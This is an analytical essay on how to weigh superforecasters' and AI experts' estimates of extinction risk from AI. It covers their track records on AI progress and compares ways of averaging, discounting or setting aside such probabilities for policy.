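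Tetlock attributed the best forecasters' success more to how they think than to expertise. According to *Asking Better Questions*, they take randomness seriously and change their minds when the facts change. He also found that "foxes", who draw on many theories, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one. A sceptic could cite this finding against any estimate of AI risk that rests on a single long theoretical argument.

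The main appeal of using superforecasters to estimate existential risk is that people don't become superforecasters by worrying about extinction. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out that superforecasters are a self-selected group, but they joined because they enjoy forecasting, which has no obvious connection with how dangerous they think AI is.

IFP also argues that even if the best expert is more accurate than the best generalist, an official may have no way of telling which expert that is. She can look up a forecaster's scores in seconds, so in practice she may be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert. Outsiders may also speak more freely. Someone at an agency that funds research, for example, may be under pressure to sound hopeful about the projects it has backed.

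### How large the advantage is

Popular accounts claimed that superforecasters had beaten American intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. The figure became public in 2013 through a leak to a *Washington Post* columnist. The best source Leech and Yagudin could find for it was an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method of combining forecasts with a prediction market where analysts traded. On a version of the Brier score, the project scored 0.15 and the analysts 0.23, a difference of about 35%.

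Much of that difference may come from how each side combined its forecasts. The project gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. Goldstein and colleagues picked this method afterwards as the most accurate of those they tried, although several others did almost as well. When they compared the project's own prediction market with the analysts' market, the volunteers' advantage was only about 10% and was not statistically significant. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

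The paper also did not test superforecasters on their own. The project's pool contained thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, concedes in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The analysts may also have been answering questions outside their expertise. One commenter on the review gave the hypothetical example of a Horn of Africa specialist trying to predict the price of the rouble.

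Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public, but found surprisingly few studies that compared them with experts. In the best of these, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In a project described by IFP, with 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters, and said the best results come from using both forecasters and experts.

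Each group has been more accurate in some cases. Users of Metaculus beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths, although *A quick and crude comparison* had found the experts slightly ahead on early data. In early December 2021, US intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, but Metaculus users didn't think an invasion more likely than not until mid-February. A few days before the battle of Kyiv, they put the chance of Russian troops entering the city at 15%.

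In March 2022, three months before the XPT began, Leech and Yagudin suspected that expertise might matter more in AI than in other subjects, because predicting how a model's abilities will grow with its size requires understanding machine learning. They suggested, with only 40% confidence, looking for competent machine learning researchers who like forecasting instead of relying on generalists.

### The first 38 results from the tournament

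In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT's first 38 resolved questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Some of that gap may reflect effort, because the tournament's participants typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts.

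The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That is more than five times the largest gap between groups, so on these questions, asking many people mattered much more than choosing which group to ask.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The median forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, but they did not beat the trend rule. Leech and Yagudin had been 95% confident that forecasters outperform simple models.

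The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Scores on such questions can't easily distinguish a forecaster who expects upheaval from one who doesn't. Suppose 4 of 38 possible upheavals occur. A forecaster who gave each a 5% chance would have an average Brier score of 0.097, while one who gave each a 15% chance, three times as high, would score 0.096.

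The results on AI were much less even. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
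| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off in all four cases. These results are not independent, because language models were improving generally. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' judgment of AI by about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

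In all six cases, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. This is consistent with people tending to study technologies they find promising, though six questions are too few to establish it. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they had chosen to study a technology that then advanced unusually fast.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

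The Institute also found no relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This undermines the main reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to the experts' 3%. That preference assumes that skill on short-run questions carries over to forecasting extinction. If it did, the participants who were most accurate on short-run questions should have tended to give lower estimates than the rest if the low estimates were right, or higher ones if the high estimates were right.

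A weak connection could still have gone unnoticed, because luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.15. Among 100 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that large about one time in seven. Skilled forecasters might also make smaller errors about extinction in both directions, so that their estimates cluster more tightly than other people's but have the same average.

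The specialists were as accurate as the people whom Tetlock and others had picked for accuracy, which is somewhat better than critics of expert judgment would have predicted. But the XPT's experts had volunteered for a forecasting tournament, and about half dropped out before the end, so specialists in general may be less accurate. Their record also doesn't support their estimates of extinction risk, since equally accurate participants gave much lower ones.

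The public's score is a reason to inform people before asking for their forecasts, even if they did not select themselves. The score provides little evidence of how well randomly chosen people would forecast after months of study. Accuracy did not differ between worried and unworried participants, so the accuracy results give no reason to stop asking how each group formed.

The experts' better record on AI might seem to be a reason to trust them about AI risk in particular. But an estimate of that risk has at least two parts:

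P(catastrophe from AI) ≈ P(*C*) × P(catastrophe | *C*),

where *C* is the arrival of very capable AI. Benchmark questions test only the first part, and that is not where people disagree most. In the eight-week project, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, the sceptics gave such AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the concerned group gave it 88%. Yet their final medians for existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. Dividing each median by the group's probability of *C* gives a risk of about 0.13% if such AI arrives on the sceptics' view, and 23% on the concerned group's. A sceptic who became certain that it was coming would have almost no reason to move.

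The date when powerful AI arrives matters more than the formula implies, because early arrival leaves less time to prepare. LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Suppose a superforecaster accepts that ratio and puts the risk of extinction at 1% if powerful AI comes early and 0.2% if it comes late. Raising her probability of early arrival from 20% to 70% would raise her overall estimate from 0.36% to 0.76%. A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated AI progress has reason to raise her estimate of the risk, but in this example even a large correction only about doubles it, and the experts' 3% is still about four times as high.

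### Newer scores and revised timelines

Forecasts made since 2025 have continued to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In LEAP, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

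The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

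Experts have still made very large errors. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd's comparison has the same weakness as the four AI questions in the XPT. Most of the forecasts depend on one underlying trend, so a person who expected fast progress for bad reasons would also score well. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and had already argued publicly that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. The cautious majority of forecasters has been right so far about the economy. They expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any.

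Respondents to one survey, most of whom were worried about AI, also predicted test scores better than effects on the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

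| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Their worry evidently didn't keep them from forecasting AI progress well, and they weren't worried enough about biological danger. But they expected three times as much public concern as there was. Extinction would depend on how people and institutions respond to AI as well as on what it can do, and forecasters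 have less data on those responses. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Superforecasters have changed their minds about AI more than the experts have. Their LEAP ratings of how important AI will be by 2040 rose more than the experts' did, halving the gap between the two groups in nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures.

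Superforecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than experts do, whereas in the XPT their median date was 14 years later than the experts'. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters' median date for when most of LEAP's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed was 2047, and experts' was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. The definitions differ, so the XPT and LEAP dates aren't comparable. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030.

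Even these forecasts soon seemed to underestimate AI progress. The median superforecaster thought that at the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete with that reliability would take a human expert 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

Groups that specialise in forecasting AI have also revised their dates, sometimes later and sometimes earlier. The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses humans and may destroy them. In early 2026, the scenario's authors moved their date for AI that can code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, progress had been faster than they expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that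 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly again. By the project's November update, all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down.

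*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers a round of revisions in which Sentinel, a team of forecasters who watch for signs of global catastrophe, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. So generalists and people who have long worried about AI have both shortened their timelines.

Tetlock praised superforecasters for their willingness to revise, among other qualities, but repeated revisions in the same direction are also a sign of error. A forecaster who expects to shorten her timeline again next year should shorten it now. The superforecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress since 2022, so a reader who uses their forecasts has grounds for assuming faster progress than they predict. These revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive, and nobody has published a matching series showing whether the same superforecasters now think extinction is more likely.

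The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction. It didn't find such a connection for forecasts two or three years ahead.

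## Ways to combine, discount or set aside the estimates

An official who needs a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 has two medians from the XPT, 3% from the AI experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters. The groups' track records don't show which median to use, so she may want to average them.

There are two common ways to do that. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by two, which gives 1.69%. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, then multiplies them and takes the square root:

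√(0.03/0.97 × 0.0038/0.9962) ≈ 0.0109.

Those odds correspond to a probability of about 1.07%.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one source is right, the others add nothing, and the reader can't tell which one is right. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on those grounds. A reader who thinks the superforecasters are three times as likely to be the right source can weight the average accordingly, which gives 1.04%.

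The geometric mean suits people who started with the same opinion and then gathered different evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine two people estimating a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in a separate 100. Averaging their opinions arithmetically leaves two peaks, one near 70% heads and one near 30%, although the 200 tosses together point to a fair coin. Averaging them geometrically gives the opinion of someone who had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, which has the right centre but is less confident than 200 tosses would justify.

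The XPT looks more like the first situation. Its two groups shared evidence and arguments for months and still disagreed, so the gap probably comes from how they judged the evidence. That favours the arithmetic mean, provided one of the groups is roughly right.

A commenter on the essay reports that the geometric mean consistently beats the arithmetic mean on ordinary yes-or-no questions at Metaculus. He also simulated experts who had followed the same events up to different dates. The best informed tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean gives such forecasts more influence. On extinction questions, though, a very low forecast could come from someone who knows why the danger is small or from someone who has never heard how it might arise.

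Another exchange below the essay shows that the estimates alone don't determine whether the arithmetic or geometric mean is better. Nine people put the chance of an event at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, and the geometric mean is about one in 20 million. If the event is winning a lottery, the tenth person is confused and the geometric mean is far closer. If the event is instead catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, nine people might guess from the sequence's length while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus. The arithmetic mean is then closer. Specialists in existential risk think they are like the person who looked up the sequence, while their critics think the specialists are like the person who is confused about the lottery.

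A single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, which is a practical drawback because five of the XPT's forecasters gave zero for extinction from any cause.

### When the answer lies outside the range

Any average of the two groups' estimates, 3% and 0.38%, falls between them, but the true risk may lie outside that range, as Karger warned in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. Very little research has examined whether people can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, or distinguish either from 1%. If they can't, both estimates may be much too high.

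Two reliable sources can jointly support an answer that neither gave. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 50%, find independent evidence, and each drop to 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim. The combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, so someone who trusts both experts should go to 10%.

The same calculation for extinction from AI depends heavily on the starting point. If both groups had started at 0.1% and independent evidence had moved them to 3% and 0.38%, the combined estimate would be 10.5%. If both had started at 10%, it would be 0.11%. The XPT's groups drew on much of the same evidence, so neither figure is a serious estimate. But an official who averages the medians assumes that such independent evidence is negligible.

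### How many opinions a group is worth

An average of 59 opinions, the number published from the Summit on Existential Security, sounds much firmer than a single opinion. How much firmer it is depends on whether the people tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, then *n* opinions reduce random error only as much as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

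With a correlation of 0.5, the 59 people count as 59/30, or about two, independent people. Recruiting more would hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

| People | Worth if *ρ* = 0.1 | Worth if *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 59 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that the number of people who hold a belief can still matter when they rely on one another. Someone who relies on a source may also have checked it, and might have objected if it had seemed wrong. The formula is consistent with her view for small groups. At a correlation of 0.5, a second opinion adds a third as much as an independent one would, but the 59th adds almost nothing.

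Discounting a group in this way doesn't change its average but makes it less certain, which can change the result when a reader combines groups. For example, if 80 specialists average 3% and 20 outsiders average 0.38%, weighting by headcount gives 2.5%. But if the specialists' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the outsiders' errors 0.05, the specialists count as two people and the outsiders as ten, and the combined figure falls to 0.8%.

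Nobody knows how strongly forecasters' errors about extinction are correlated. Measuring this would require many questions with known answers, to see whether people miss in the same direction. Similar forecasts don't prove a high correlation, since people may agree because they are right. The formula also treats shared error as equally likely to raise or lower the estimates. A critic who thinks self-selection has raised the specialists' estimates should therefore lower the specialists' average as well as their weight.

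### Undoing the selection

The standard way for pollsters to correct an unrepresentative sample is to weight each group by its share of the population. In a hypothetical survey of AI researchers, 80% of respondents are academics, whose estimates of existential risk average 6%, and 20% work in industry, where the average is 3%. The raw average is 5.4%. If half of all AI researchers work in industry, a pollster would give the two groups equal weight and report 4.5%.

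Reweighting a survey by respondents' traits works if the academics who replied think like academics with the same traits who didn't. It fails when people take part because of the belief that the survey measures. Worried and unworried specialists may have the same ages, degrees and employers, in which case reweighting by those traits doesn't change the estimate.

To correct for the belief itself, a pollster would have to know how much more likely worried people are to join the field. In the invented field described earlier, two-thirds of the specialists put a risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%. The table shows what everyone would have said after the same years of study, under different assumptions about who joins.

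| How much likelier the worried are to join | Corrected average |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 13.7% |
| 3 times | 8.6% |
| 8 times | 4.8% |
| 20 times | 2.7% |

A survey of the field would give the same results in all four cases. If nobody who settled on a 1% risk ever joined the field, no weighting of the responses could account for their views. Correcting for this requires data from outside the survey, for example from following up people who studied the subject and left.

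Clancy also looks for the bias in answers to a question that should have little to do with AI. XPT participants estimated the chance that asteroids, supervolcanoes or other natural events would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third most worried about AI gave a median of 0.14%, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy suspects that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general are more likely to become experts on them. He sees no reason why people who are too optimistic should do well in forecasting tournaments, where they would also learn from their mistakes to correct any general optimism.

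A pollster could use answers to the natural-disaster question to measure pessimism and reweight the experts accordingly. But this may not narrow the gap much, because the experts and superforecasters had the same median for extinction from natural causes, 0.004%. General pessimism seems to separate worried participants from calm ones better than it separates experts from superforecasters. Forecasting tournaments give little feedback about rare disasters, so a superforecaster could be well calibrated about elections and still underestimate the risk of extinction.

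### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Organisers can try to reward better estimates from the start instead of correcting them afterwards. Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what other accurate forecasters will say. In the experiment that Karger cited in support of the XPT's method, it did about as well as paying for accuracy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports that it did slightly worse on a second measure, which also covered how wide a range of outcomes people expected. All ten questions, on topics such as the weather and oil prices, resolved within a month.

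The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why the method should work. In it, each forecaster gets an independent signal about the truth, with errors that average zero, and effort makes the signal more precise. A forecaster who wants to be close to the others can then do no better than report her own signal, because it is her best guide both to the truth and to what they will say.

The argument fails if everyone's signal is, say, four points too high and nobody knows it, because they will still agree with one another and win their prizes.

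A forecaster who notices the bias has a reason to go along with it. She might believe the true risk is 1% but expect the others to say 5%. If she cares three times as much about the prize for matching them as about the truth, and weighs each miss by its square, her best answer is 4%. Karger and colleagues foresee this problem and recommend recruiting forecasters with strong records, whom nobody would expect to be biased. That is a good solution for forecasting next month's oil price, but nobody has a strong record of forecasting extinction.

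A forecaster could also do well by giving whatever answer is easiest for everyone to find. In the paper's example about deaths from future pandemics, three people could all win by submitting the figure from a quick search. The authors reply that one person known to work hard is enough to pull the others towards a careful answer, if all careful researchers would reach the same one. Careful people disagree about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the XPT's published medians give future forecasters an obvious figure to settle on.

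The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that proves more popular than people predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what share of others would say yes. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be outnumbered. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted, so the method picks it.

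Across 490 questions, the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted, made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It helped most where everyone relied on the same common knowledge. Art professionals know that most paintings are cheap, so their majority vote correctly rated a $100,000 work as expensive only about 10% of the time, although the average professional was right 30% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. People who forecast extinction may be making a similar mistake if they all start from the common knowledge that predicted disasters seldom happen.

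The method can still work when respondents are self-selected, but only if they know about the self-selection. In a hypothetical field, 80% of members would call a technology dangerous even if it were safe, and 90% would if it were dangerous. Suppose the technology is safe, so 80% call it dangerous. If the members know both figures and started with even odds, they will predict, on average, that about 85% will call it dangerous. Fewer members say "dangerous" than predicted, so the method correctly picks "safe".

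If the members wrongly believe that only 40% of them would call a safe technology dangerous, they will predict that about 69% will answer "dangerous". The actual share is 80%, which is higher than predicted, so the method picks the wrong answer. It can therefore remove a bias the group knows it has, but not one the group has overlooked. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct for misleading evidence.

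### Checking whether the choice matters

The official may not need a single number. Karger told Rodriguez that the most exciting use of the forecasts is to see whether a conclusion changes when one group's figures replace the other's. The groups' medians are 0.38% and 3%, so a safeguard that is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.1% is justified under both, and one that is worthwhile only above 10% is justified under neither. The official has to choose between the groups only if the threshold lies between the two medians.

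Clancy, whose study Karger praised as an example, found one conclusion that passes this test and one that fails. In his model, a year of science makes people healthier and richer but also brings forward the time when many people can engineer deadly viruses. He worked out how dangerous each group expects that period to be. The table uses his preferred version of the model.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
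|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Benefit of science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Risk of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future above which faster science does more harm than good | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The second row compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The figure would be 69 if there were no new viruses. Science looks like an excellent investment whichever group is right, as long as humanity doesn't go extinct.

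The last row measures the future in years of the present world's wellbeing. The experts' figures favor a pause in science if the future is discounted at any rate below about 1.4% a year, while the superforecasters' figures favor one only if the rate is no more than about 0.05%. The lowest rate in the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis was 1.1%, so an official who applied it would favor a pause on the experts' figures but not on the superforecasters'.

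Averaging the two groups' forecasts still requires choosing weights and a type of mean, and both affect the result. Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right. With those weights, the arithmetic mean gives a yearly extinction risk of about 0.006%, and a rough calculation suggests that faster science does harm if the future is worth more than about 500 years. The geometric mean gives a risk a tenth as large and a threshold of about 5,000 years. The arithmetic mean fits Clancy's view better, because his 3 in 4 is the chance that one group is right and the other wrong. Giving the experts a one in four chance of being right therefore lowers the threshold from 19,000 years to 500.

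Clancy favours the superforecasters partly because the experts may be too pessimistic, and partly because the XPT participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates themselves. Among experts, the most accurate fifth at predicting others' answers put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 32%. But people with unusual views tend to misjudge what others think, whether or not those views are correct.

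He also cites a small track record. For a 2014 report, futurists and biosecurity experts gave ranges for how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 attacks and the low ends to 1.23. One attack took place, which favours the low ends by only about 2 to 1 if attacks happen independently.

He then gives two reasons why even the experts' figures might not justify slowing science down. The dangerous discoveries may already exist, so that a pause would come too late, or faster science may shorten the dangerous period by producing defences sooner. He gives each a 50% chance, which leaves a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He concedes that a 6% chance of losing an enormously valuable future could still outweigh everything else, but he distrusts models applied so far beyond experience.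 He recommends pursuing faster science and protection against new viruses as separate goals.

A conclusion that holds for both medians could still be wrong, because the true risk may lie outside them, so a stricter test would use a wider range. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Few expensive policies would seem justified at both ends of that range.

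### Setting the numbers aside

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all. Their argument is partly about legitimacy. A state that restricts what people may do has to give reasons those people could accept, and a forecaster's estimate of 3% is not such a reason. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a number.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past cases of similar drivers, but people who look for cases similar to extinction from AI end up with the extinction of animals or the Industrial Revolution. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal makes a related point about counting deaths AI has already caused. The trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems instead of the future ones people fear.

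A forecaster could instead reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but nobody has one for how AI and governments will develop, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read XPT participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines. They conclude that the medians mostly measure how much each group worries about AI.

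They think pooling forecasts doesn't help, because the forecasters may share a bias. They suspect self-selection among superforecasters as well as experts, since the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. They discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high, because they believe people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. This is a poor way to find out how large a risk is, since estimates that are too low matter just as much, though it may be a fair rule for deciding when a government can limit freedom.

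The usual reply is that refusing to state a probability doesn't avoid relying on one. Karger made this point to Rodriguez, saying that people who hold hearings on AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter. Ignoring the risk also implies a probability. Suppose a precaution would cost $5 trillion and halve the risk of a disaster that a government values avoiding at $1,000 trillion. The precaution pays for itself if the risk is above 1%, so a government that weighs costs against benefits and turns it down is acting as if the risk were lower.

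This shows that officials can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't make a 3% estimate more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the arithmetic and still say that a government needs better grounds than a poll before it spends the $5 trillion. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but the same reader doubted that they could know this when they find the risk so hard to estimate.

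Another reader pointed out that an official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which she can't learn from the overall probability. Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring partly for such questions. They asked two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters how many American Covid deaths each of 13 policies would prevent if the government adopted it immediately, then ranked the policies by their answers.

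Organisers could ask experts and superforecasters to rank safeguards against AI in the same way. The groups might agree on which safeguard would remove the largest share of the risk, even though their estimates of that risk differ eightfold. An official with a fixed budget for AI safety could then spend it without deciding which group is right. She would still need an estimate of the risk to decide how big that budget should be, or whether to spend the money on preventing pandemics instead.
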